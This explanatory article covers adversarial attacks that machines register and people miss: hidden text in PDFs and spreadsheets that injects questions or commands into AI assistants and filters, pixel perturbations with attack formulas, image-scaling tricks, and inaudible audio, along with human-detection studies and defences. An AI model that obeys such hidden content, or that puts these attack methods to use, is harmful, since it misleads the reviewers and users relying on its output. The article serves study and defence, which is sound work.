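# Adversarial attacks that machines register and people do not see, and why human spot checks miss them

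## What the model reads and what the reviewer sees

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an input that someone has deliberately altered to change the system's decision. Some altered inputs look strange at a glance. Others change the model's answer even though a person given the same image, recording or document notices nothing. These unnoticeable attacks cause the most trouble when an organisation uses a model to sort many items and has staff check a few of the results.

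*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with two PDF versions of an Algebra II quiz. On paper they look identical, with five questions, a worked example that earns no marks and an optional challenge. The second file also contains hidden text, which is present in the file but not legible to a reader. Part of it is a sixth question, the equation t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, in a fresh session with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. With the plain version, both assistants solved the five questions and the challenge. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth question correctly (t is 3 or 8).

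The hidden text also included commands. One told an AI solver to identify its provider and version, another concerned a cryptographic signature, and a third came from *The Shining*. Prompt injection means placing content in material an AI processes in order to change what the AI does with it. The content can give the model a command (instruction injection) or only add false or concealed facts (data injection). Neither assistant visibly carried out the odd commands, and Claude even noted on its answer sheet that the sixth question was in the text layer and not on the printed page. Both assistants still did the extra work. Howard ran each combination of assistant and quiz only once, so the four answer sheets can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an assistant of late 2026 can recognise that a document is peculiar and still include the peculiar part in its answer. A teacher would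 have learned of the sixth question from Claude's answer sheet, but not from a grade alone.

The reviewer's view of an item is what a person is shown, such as the rendered page, the full-size picture, or the audible sound. The model's view is the data that reaches the model. In Howard's altered quiz, the reviewer's view has five numbered questions and the model's view has six.

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, define the relation between the two views more exactly. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) the set of claims that an extraction program e passes to the model. A claim is material if it changes the answer to the question at hand. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. It is complete if Xₑ(D) includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result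 of the task. The sixth question breaks soundness. The subscript e shows that the model's view depends on both the file and the software that prepares it. The reviewer's view also depends on software, so Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, defines what a person sees relative to a particular Office application, since Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently.

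### How a file becomes model input

Computers store text using the Unicode standard, which assigns a number to each character. The Latin letter "a" is 97, and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is 1072. Characters that look the same but have different numbers are called homoglyphs. Unicode also contains invisible characters, which software stores and processes but does not display. Before a language model receives a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (common words, fragments of words, sometimes single characters) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model processes only these token numbers, not the shapes of the letters. Replacing one letter with a homoglyph therefore leaves the word looking the same to a reader but usually changes the tokens the model receives.

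PDFs add another difficulty because they handle the appearance of text separately from the identity of its characters. A PDF page is essentially a list of drawing commands, each of which places a run of character codes at some position, and a font supplies the shape to draw for each code. This is enough for a screen or printer, but searching and copying require the identity of each character. *Extraction of Text Content*, the part of the PDF standard on this subject, distinguishes the meaning of a text from "its rendered appearance". The text that software can recover from the file is its text layer.

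Liu and Ming explain that an extractor, the program that recovers this text, interprets a code by first looking in the file for a table that maps codes to Unicode. If there is none, it uses the names that the font gives to its shapes, and if those are missing too, it uses the bare code. The standard does not require the table to agree with the shapes, so a font can draw one letter while the table gives another. Most uses of this freedom are innocent. A scanned PDF, for example, is typically a photograph of the page with invisible text laid over it. *text system*, the documentation of an open-source PDF tool, explains that this invisible text lets people search the scan and copy from it. An outright ban on invisible text would therefore catch many ordinary scans.

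Office files can also show a person something different from what a model reads. Li describes a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000. A number format that accountants use every day makes Excel display figures in thousands, so the person who approves the budget sees $1,000. Widely used extractors ignore the format and pass on 1,000,000. Li surveyed ten extractors and found 19 places in Office files where at least one extractor reads content that a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one drops content that a person can see. The number-format trick misled all four chat assistants in the study, and three of the four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials.

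A service could avoid much of this by giving the model an image of each page instead of the extracted text. Many do not, partly because text extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much, according to Li. The large providers use both methods. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, Claude receives an image of each PDF page and the extracted text. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for PDFs. For Word files and slides, however, OpenAI's service extracts only text, and for spreadsheets it parses at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet. Having both the image and the text might explain how Claude could tell that Howard's sixth question was missing from the page, though Howard did not control how either assistant processed the file.

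Models can still rely on a PDF's hidden text when they also receive the page image. Liu and Ming built test documents around 25 ways in which a PDF's extracted text can differ from its rendered page, and in March 2026 submitted them to seven commercial services, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every service gave answers based on the unseen text for at least 12 of the 25, and the worst did so for 21. One success in ten attempts was enough to count, but 161 of the 169 successful combinations of document type, task and service worked in at least eight attempts out of ten. When Liu and Ming removed the manipulation and left the visible page unchanged, none of the 1,260 runs produced a false answer of this kind.

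An image reaches a model as a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its red, green and blue brightness. Most services shrink large pictures first, so a reviewer who opens the original sees a version that the model never receives. Anthropic limits the longer edge to 1,568 or 2,576 pixels, depending on the model, and the model then processes the picture in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, which Anthropic calls visual tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels makes 35,344 blocks at its original size and 2,500 after resizing, about a fourteenth as many.

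Sound is reduced in a similar way. A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures (samples) that voltage at fixed intervals. gemini_ex's *Gemini.Live.Audio*, the documentation of a third-party library for Google's live voice service, gives the input format as 16,000 samples a second on a single channel. Samples at that rate can represent tones up to 8,000 hertz, while a young adult can hear up to about 20,000. If a higher tone gets past the filter that should remove it before sampling, it appears in the data as a lower tone that nobody in the room could have heard. As of April 2025, Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* stated that Gemini merged all channels of a recording into one and represented each second of sound as 32 tokens.

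### Three gaps between the two views

The simplest gap arises when the reviewer is never shown the change. Howard's sixth question is an example, as are invisible characters and the stored million behind Li's $1,000. *PhantomLint* (2025), a study of hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, lists some common ways to hide text, such as matching its colour to the background, making it tiny, placing it under an image or putting it outside the visible part of the page. In all these cases, the change is already in the file when the reviewer opens it, so a person who looked at the extracted text instead of the page could find it.

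With a conversion gap, the change appears only when software or hardware prepares the item for the model. Someone can compose a picture so that a pattern invisible at full size appears when a service shrinks it. Microphones can turn sound that people do not hear into a signal that a speech system picks up. Documents can have conversion gaps too. Liu and Ming show a two-column page that a person reads across, row by row. Some extractors process the whole left column first and so attach words to the wrong neighbours. A search for hidden text finds nothing on such a page because every word is visible. The reviewer would have to inspect the item in exactly the form the model received.

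The last gap arises when the person and the model receive the same data but only the model reacts to a change in it. The standard case is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input chosen to alter a model's output. In an image, it may shift the brightness of many pixels by amounts too slight for a person to notice or care about, and the model then names a different object. A better display would not close this gap, because the altered pixels are already on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer can still say what the picture shows and compare that with the model's label.

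### Filters and the people who check them

An AI filter is a model that sorts items into those that pass and those that fail before people see some of them. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a set of slides for the PDF Association, shows the typical setup for documents as a text extractor that feeds an AI pass/fail checker. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job, an AI filter passes 100, and a recruiter opens 20 of those to see whether the filter is working. The recruiter is doing a spot check, which means a person inspects a sample of the items an AI filter has sorted.

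Suppose also that one of the 20 résumés lists, in hidden text, a certificate that the job requires and the applicant does not have. The recruiter can spot-check the résumé in two ways. In an appearance check, the recruiter looks for signs of tampering, finds a clean page with an ordinary layout, and lets the résumé through. In a decision check, the recruiter decides the case afresh from the visible page, preferably without knowing the filter's decision, and then compares the two. The recruiter finds no certificate, would have rejected the applicant, and now has to explain why the filter did not.

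The decision check can raise false alarms because recruiters and filters also disagree for ordinary reasons, so a mismatch is a reason to examine the file, not proof of cheating. The check can also miss hidden text. If the applicant would have passed on the visible résumé alone, the text causes no disagreement and the recruiter doesn't learn of it. Still, the check addresses what the attacker wants, which is a different decision. Li writes that the risk with Office files is highest when one person looks over the document and another relies on the model's report of it, and names résumé screening as a place where different people already fill these two roles. Such an attack doesn't have to fool anyone who compares the page with the model's answer.

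Who gains from an attack depends on the filter. A selective filter picks a few items out of many, as in hiring or paper review, while a blocking filter stops the bad items and lets most through, as in spam filtering or content moderation. In both cases, a successful attack puts the attacker's item among those that passed. People usually read what a selective filter passes, because they mean to hire or publish someone, but hardly anybody rereads the mail that a spam filter lets through. A reviewer who inspects only the quarantine folder will never see the successful attacks. Li's spreadsheet fits neither pattern, because its author wants a stranger's assistant to report a wrong figure, which need not involve a filter.

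### Search engines and spam

Hiding text from people while showing it to machines is older than language models. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that about 25 years ago website owners wrote keywords in white on a white background, so that search engines would count them but visitors would not see them. Spammers added harmless words to their messages. Many early spam filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, so enough harmless words could pull a message's total below the spam threshold. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could automatically discover which words would get a message past another. Recipients could often see the added words but ignored them, which makes this an early response gap. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites PDF Mirage, an attack that predates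 current language models, in which a manipulated document showed people one text and gave online services another. Hidden words could do little to a search engine beyond changing a page's ranking, but a language model can treat a hidden sentence as a fact about an applicant or as an instruction.

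## Small pixel changes and whether people notice them

Unlike hidden text, an adversarial perturbation is in pixels shown on the reviewer's screen. Researchers have tested in several ways whether people notice it. Some asked people whether a picture looked altered. Some told people that a machine had mislabelled a picture and asked them to guess what label it had given. Others measured whether an alteration influenced people's own judgments, even when it looked like meaningless noise. These tests measure separate abilities, and people do well at some and badly at others.

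### The discovery

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most are neural networks, which pass a picture's numbers through many layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of example pictures well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues used a computer to search for the smallest change to a correctly labelled photograph that would make a network label it differently. In one example, the network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich", though a person would still have called it a school bus. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different structure or different training photographs. Researchers call this transfer, and because of it an attacker may not need a copy of the model under attack.

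A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the slow search with a single calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known example, a network recognised a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after they added a faint pattern. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that this pattern was too weak for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store. Such a file records each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change that can reach a reviewer is one full step, which makes the panda better evidence about networks than about what reviewers can see.

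Most later studies give the strength of a perturbation in these steps. A strength of 8/255 means that no red, green or blue value in the picture changes by more than eight steps out of 255.

### The attack formulas

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called their calculation the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, and x′ is the altered picture. The correct label is y, and θ stands for all the network's weights. J is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), and ε is the strength of the attack. Each colour value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by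 ε in the direction that increases the loss. The attack leaves the weights fixed, whereas training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust them and reduce the loss.

A single step works well only if the loss changes at a roughly constant rate over the whole distance, which is often untrue. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

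xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the picture after t steps and α is the size of one step, usually smaller than ε. The projection Π pulls back any colour value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

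Both formulas require the weights θ, which the owner of a commercial model keeps private. An attacker can instead run the calculation on other networks and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target. Elsayed and colleagues computed their perturbations against ten networks at once and tested the altered pictures on two others. The attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the type of picture.

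### Why such small changes work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed the weakness on networks behaving too much like a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "panda" as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a colour value and each w its weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose also that the weights average 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. The attacker moves every value by one step of 1/255, which is too small to see, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every change then lowers the score, by a total of 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.59.

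If the attacker tossed a coin for each direction instead, most of the effects would cancel. With every weight 0.001 in size, the score would typically move by about 0.0015, nearly 400 times less. This is why a network can withstand ordinary camera noise and still fail under an attack of the same strength. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which left its strength unchanged but put its pattern in the wrong places. The flipped perturbations changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

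If an attack's effect depends on the sum of small changes over many values, large pictures should be easier to attack than small ones. Measurements in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) fit this. On pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a one-step attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary bird-species classifier from 73.7% to 0.15%. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which have a 49th as many values, an attack of the same strength cut a ten-class classifier's accuracy from 91.7% to 39.2%. The comparison is rough, because 200 bird species are also harder to tell apart than ten broad classes.

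Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), objected that the linear argument is incomplete. A shift of 0.59 changes the label only if the panda's score was less than 0.59 ahead of the next class, and the argument does not explain why the lead would be that small. They also found that some linear classifiers do not have this weakness. They argue that the weakness arises when the boundary between two classes runs too close to the training pictures.

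A different explanation starts from what networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from a picture, scaled so that it averages zero. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over all pictures. A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

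E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Some features are useful but not robust: they help a network predict the labels of ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the picture. Training rewards only correct labels, so it does not discourage a network from using such features. People rely on them little or not at all, so they see no reason for the label to change.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with mislabelled pictures. They might take a photograph of a dog, perturb it until an existing network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, choosing the target classes at random, so the labels looked like nonsense to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right on a ten-class task, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations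 must have contained real information about the classes, because the visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels.

This also explains transfer, because two networks that learn from similar photographs will tend to pick up the same features. It does not explain every attack. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing from them. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues also stress, in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020), that training pictures cover only a small part of all possible pictures. Outside that part, a network still has to output a label, which may be meaningless. The paper describes the question as unsettled. The explanations are compatible, and a reviewer faces the same difficulty under all of them, because the changes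 that affect a network most need not be the ones a person notices.

### Noticing that a picture has changed

The smallest perturbations are invisible even to people who are looking for them. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, recruited 50 people online to judge whether two pictures shown one after the other were completely identical. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, with a tenth of a second between them, and participants had up to ten seconds to answer. The pictures were identical in half of the trials, so guessing would give 50% correct answers. Participants scored 51% when the perturbations were very faint. They scored 97.4% on occasional trials with two entirely different photographs, so they were paying attention.

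Guo and colleagues measured the strength of a change by its overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the 51% is for changes of length 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a length of 1.73. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 alters each color value by about two thirds of one brightness step. They designed these changes to alter the activity of nerve cells in a monkey's brain, not to fool a classifier. The result therefore shows how faint a change has to be for people not to see it, but not how often they would miss an attack on a working system.

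Redgrave and Czajka tested perturbations that fool classifiers. They asked 330 people to judge 50 pictures of birds each, made up of ten photographs in five versions: the original and perturbations of one, two, four and eight steps. Before starting, participants saw an unaltered picture beside one with an eight-step change, and another beside one with a one-step change, with a warning that the difference might be hard to see. They then said whether each picture had been perturbed.

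Participants almost always missed the one-step changes. They recognised most of the altered pictures at four steps and over 80% at eight. These rates mean little without the rate at which participants also flagged clean pictures, since someone who answered "perturbed" every time would catch every altered picture. But false alarms were probably uncommon, because participants who often flagged clean pictures would also have flagged many of the one-step pictures.

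These results do little to reassure an organisation that relies on human inspection. An attacker does not need eight steps when one step already cuts an unprotected bird classifier's accuracy to 0.15%. The survey was also easier than a real inspection, because participants knew that many of the pictures were altered, had just seen what to look for, and saw each photograph five times, so they could compare one version with their memory of another.

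An attacker who wants a network to give a particular wrong label with high certainty may have to make larger changes. Göpfert and colleagues required their attacks on Inception v3, a network from 2015, to produce a chosen wrong label with 99% certainty. They altered each of 80 photographs in two ways, once with a standard attack and once with a concealed attack that confined the changes to visually busy parts of the picture. A faint pattern is harder to see in foliage than in a clear sky or on a plain wall. Thirty-five participants saw each original paired with itself, with the standard version and with the concealed version. They viewed each pair for five seconds and chose "Identical" or "Different".

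People shown two copies of the same picture nearly always answered "Identical". They noticed the standard attack more often than not. They answered "Identical" for most of the concealed versions, but less often than for true duplicates, so even these changes were sometimes noticeable. The difference between the two attacks was very large (2.29 standard deviations). How visible a perturbation is therefore depends on where it is in the picture as well as how strong it is.

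These participants saw the original beside the altered version. Someone who spot-checks an AI filter's output normally has only the item that the applicant, seller or user submitted. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that situation by showing 130 people one picture at a time and asking whether each was "natural and realistic". Participants accepted 77.3% of the pictures with perturbations of up to 16 steps on the main object, twice the strength that most people in the bird survey recognised. They accepted 80.7% of pictures in which the attack imitated the colours and textures of another photograph of the same kind of object, and 19.0% of those in which it was a conspicuous patch.

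People flagged over 80% of eight-step changes in one study but accepted 77% of sixteen-step changes in another, most likely because the studies asked different questions. Redgrave and Czajka showed people examples of perturbations and then asked them to find others, while Duan and colleagues asked only whether a picture looked natural. A slightly grainy photograph can be both perturbed and natural-looking, since poor cameras and heavy compression also produce grain. The studies also used different pictures and attacks. Duan and colleagues did not report how often people accepted unaltered photographs, so we can't tell how much of the 23% rejection rate was due to the attack and how much to photographs that looked odd anyway. Still, a recruiter or moderator who has never seen a perturbed picture is more like the participants in Duan and colleagues' study than those in Redgrave and Czajka's.

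However, some attacks require perturbations large enough to see. Duan and colleagues printed their pictures and photographed them again, as an attacker would have to do to fool a camera in the street. In one test the standard attack needed a strength of 128 steps, half the full range of brightness, and in another it failed even at that strength. Attackers also have to make larger changes to fool networks hardened against attack, and according to Göpfert and colleagues this leads to visible marks. Their experiment shows that an attacker can partly hide these marks, so a clean-looking picture is weak evidence that nobody has altered it.

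### Guessing the machine's mistake

A reviewer who notices a strange pattern might be able to work out what it does. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess the labels. Each experiment had 200 participants, except one with 400. The first used 48 abstract images that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labeled "bagel". Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance. When the alternative was the network's second-ranked label ("pretzel" for the golden blob), 91% of participants tended to prefer the top-ranked one.

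A reviewer would notice the abstract images, because they do not look like ordinary pictures. Three later experiments are closer to a spot check. One used 100 handwritten digits with pixels altered so that a network mislabeled them, for example labeling a 4 as a 7. When asked to identify the network's label, 89% of participants did better than chance. In another, a small patch of noise near the corner of a photograph changed the network's label, for example from daisy to jaguar. For all 22 of these photographs, people preferred the network's label to a random one. In the third, people did better than chance on 78% of computer-generated objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that a network labeled a power drill.

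Zhou and Firestone conclude that such images share visible features with the things that networks mistake them for. But their participants had a lot of help. In all but one experiment, they knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, and in half of the experiments they had only two labels to choose from. A person who can pick "jaguar" over a random label would not necessarily look at a daisy and think of a jaguar. The patterns were also visible, and in the digits the alterations covered up to 14% of the pixels.

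Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could guess the machine's wrong label when the changes are faint and spread over the whole picture. They say people would probably not pick "gibbon" as the machine's label for the panda, even with only two labels to choose from. They add that these changes are fragile, because a slight rotation or rescaling often restores the correct label, and that we may learn more from them about the limits of eyesight than about how people recognise objects. The fragility matters less when an attacker uploads a file directly, since the attacker can allow for the service's processing in advance. Guessing the machine's error is therefore most useful to an investigator who already has a suspicious picture, and of little use to a reviewer looking for one.

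### Being swayed without noticing

A perturbation might also affect people's own judgment of a picture. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 participants pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black and white, and asking them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The perturbations pushed networks towards the wrong answer and had a strength of 32 steps, which the experimenters deliberately made large enough to notice. Participants made more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes than on pictures with the same perturbation upside down, so general loss of quality can't be the whole reason. For one of the three groups of pictures (spiders and snakes), the difference between the upright and upside-down perturbations was only borderline.

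In another part of the experiment, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed so that a network would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance would predict. Elsayed and colleagues had added a blurring step to their networks to imitate the human eye, which may have helped the effect carry over to people. When people had unlimited time, the perturbations generally did not change their answers.

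People take longer than 63 milliseconds to review a document or photograph, so Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They also reduced the strength of the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps, and showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment with 389 people, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class. Participants were asked which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, which looked more like the other class. Because both versions show the same omelette, the visible content can't decide the answer, and people who simply preferred the sharper picture would choose it whichever question they were asked.

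At a strength of two steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The human figure is only two points above guessing, but with so many participants it was statistically reliable, and the effect grew with the strength of the perturbation. Two related experiments, with 389 and 396 people, found the same tendency. Some features that networks use evidently influence people slightly, even though people do not knowingly use them, which qualifies the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

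The influence was usually too weak to make people misidentify an object. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single pictures and asked what they were, people made few errors even at 16 steps. At 32 steps and without a time limit, they confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was upside down. The pattern may have caused some of that increase by covering important parts of the animal. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a small bias could matter across a large population, for example if someone made a politician's photograph look slightly more trustworthy, but they did not test judgments of that kind.

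Guo and colleagues recorded from single nerve cells in the part of a monkey's visual cortex that represents objects, and found cells that responded to perturbations too weak for their human observers to detect. A somewhat stronger change could make a cell respond to a picture of a dog as vigorously as it normally did to its preferred kind of object. The cells were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in networks hardened against attack. Guo and colleagues suggest that either human vision is less robust than it seems or some later stage in the brain corrects the errors.

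People are poor at noticing faint changes to a picture but good at saying what it shows, so checking the model's decision can expose errors that checking the picture's appearance would miss. This works only if the reviewer knows the right answer. Most people could not name 200 species of bird, so they would not notice if an attack made the model label one species of sparrow as another.

### Current models and the best measured defences

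Most of the classifiers in these experiments date from before 2020. Newer vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in words, are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on openly available image models and submitted the altered images to commercial services whose weights they did not have. They tried to make each service describe a different picture, and counted an attack as successful if the description matched that picture closely enough in an automatic comparison. At a strength of 16 steps, they reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1.

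*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version of the attack, with success rates of 100% against GPT-5, 97% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% against Anthropic's Claude 4.0. The wide gap between providers shows that the attack does not transfer equally well to every model, and these figures may not hold for the models that have since replaced them. A strength of 16 steps is well within the range that trained observers can recognise, but Duan and colleagues' untrained participants accepted most pictures at that strength as natural.

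The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Madry and colleagues looked instead for weights that give a low loss after an attacker has done the worst permitted damage to each picture:

min over θ of E[max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part of the formula is the attack, in practice a run of projected gradient descent on every training picture. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on birds, adversarial training raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 0.15% to 27.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 73.7% to 34.6%. Such a loss follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account, because the training removes features that were fragile but useful. Redgrave and Czajka's own method leaves the important parts of each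 picture unperturbed during training. Its accuracy was 57.2% on clean pictures and 44.0% under a one-step attack, but only 1.6% under an eight-step attack, compared with 4.6% for standard adversarial training.

Other groups have measured much better results on easier tasks and with far more computing power. Researchers usually compare defences using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks, because many defences that looked strong at first only stopped one particular attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) reports 75.3% accuracy under eight-step attacks, which means the classifier still fails on about a quarter of the attacked pictures. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it reports 62.1% under four-step attacks.

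Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), estimated that accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test would level off at about 90% however large the networks became. They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too. Because the pictures were so small and the network so resistant, the attack sometimes had to change a picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object. In those cases both the person and the network were wrong by the original label, so comparing their answers would not have revealed an attack.

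AutoAttack can show only that four known methods failed, and a better attack may still succeed. Certified defences offer a proof instead. The most widely used one, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear majority is safe. If at least a share p of noisy copies would receive the winning label, with p above one half, no change shorter than

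R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, for example, R is about 0.5. Because the computer estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

Carlini and colleagues, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of length 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of one brightness step. A change of one full step in every value has a length of about 1.5, which the guarantee does not cover, yet participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey almost always missed changes of that strength.

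## Resized images and inaudible commands

With pictures, the conversion gap usually arises when the system shrinks them. Many older classifiers accepted only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and current services still shrink large uploads to save computing power.

### How shrinking can replace a picture

Suppose a service reduces a picture from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 500 by 500. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each 8-by-8 block and ignores the other 63. An attacker who knows which pixels the software copies can replace the entire small picture by changing 250,000 of the original's 16 million pixels, or 1.6%. At full size, the changed pixels are isolated dots, so the picture looks nearly the same as before.

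Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the search for such pictures. In one of their examples, a photograph of a sheep turns into a wolf when software shrinks it. They look for the smallest change Δ to an innocent picture S that makes its reduced version match a chosen picture T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition requires every pixel of the reduced picture to be within ε of T. Unlike the gradient formulas for perturbations, this one does not involve the model, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the final size. The model receives a clear picture of a wolf and correctly labels it a wolf, so training the model to resist perturbations would not help.

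Most software uses smoother methods than nearest-neighbour sampling. Bilinear scaling computes each new pixel as a weighted average of a few neighbouring pixels, and bicubic scaling uses a wider neighbourhood. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much protection this gives. If software shrinks each side by a factor β and averages over a window σ pixels wide, the share of the original pixels that affect the result is at most

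r = (σ/β)²

In the tested versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries, the window was 2 pixels wide for bilinear scaling and 4 for bicubic, regardless of the picture's size. When each side of the picture is shrunk by a factor of 8 (β = 8), at most 6.25% of the pixels affect the result for bilinear scaling and 25% for bicubic, and those near the edge of a window have little effect. An attacker can lower these shares by uploading a larger picture.

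Area scaling takes the plain average of every pixel in the block. Suppose a block has a brightness of 200 and the attacker wants the new pixel to be 50. With nearest-neighbour sampling, the attacker only has to darken one pixel by 150. With area scaling, the attacker has to remove 64 × 150 = 9,600 units of brightness from the block, an average of 150 per pixel, which makes the large picture just as dark there. Pillow, another common library, gets a similar benefit by widening its bilinear and bicubic windows as the picture gets larger.

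Quiring and colleagues showed attack pictures to 36 people, who chose what they could see from three options: the visible subject, the hidden one and something unrelated. With OpenCV or TensorFlow, when each side shrank by more than a factor of five, participants missed the hidden subject in most pictures. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always found it. Having the hidden subject among the options made the task easier. But the test also counted an attack as successful if someone noticed odd specks and could not tell what they depicted, so it does not show how often people would have found the pictures suspicious.

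Quiring and colleagues also designed a filter for services that want to keep a vulnerable scaling method. It replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method also uses. After filtering, a classifier gave at least 99.6% of the attack pictures the label of the visible picture. When they attacked their own filter, they had to alter so many pixels that the hidden picture showed through in the vast majority of cases. Adaptive attacks on area scaling also left the hidden picture visible every time. Few defences against adversarial perturbations have done this well, probably because resizing, unlike a neural network, is a short, fully known calculation.

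### From a wrong label to a hidden command

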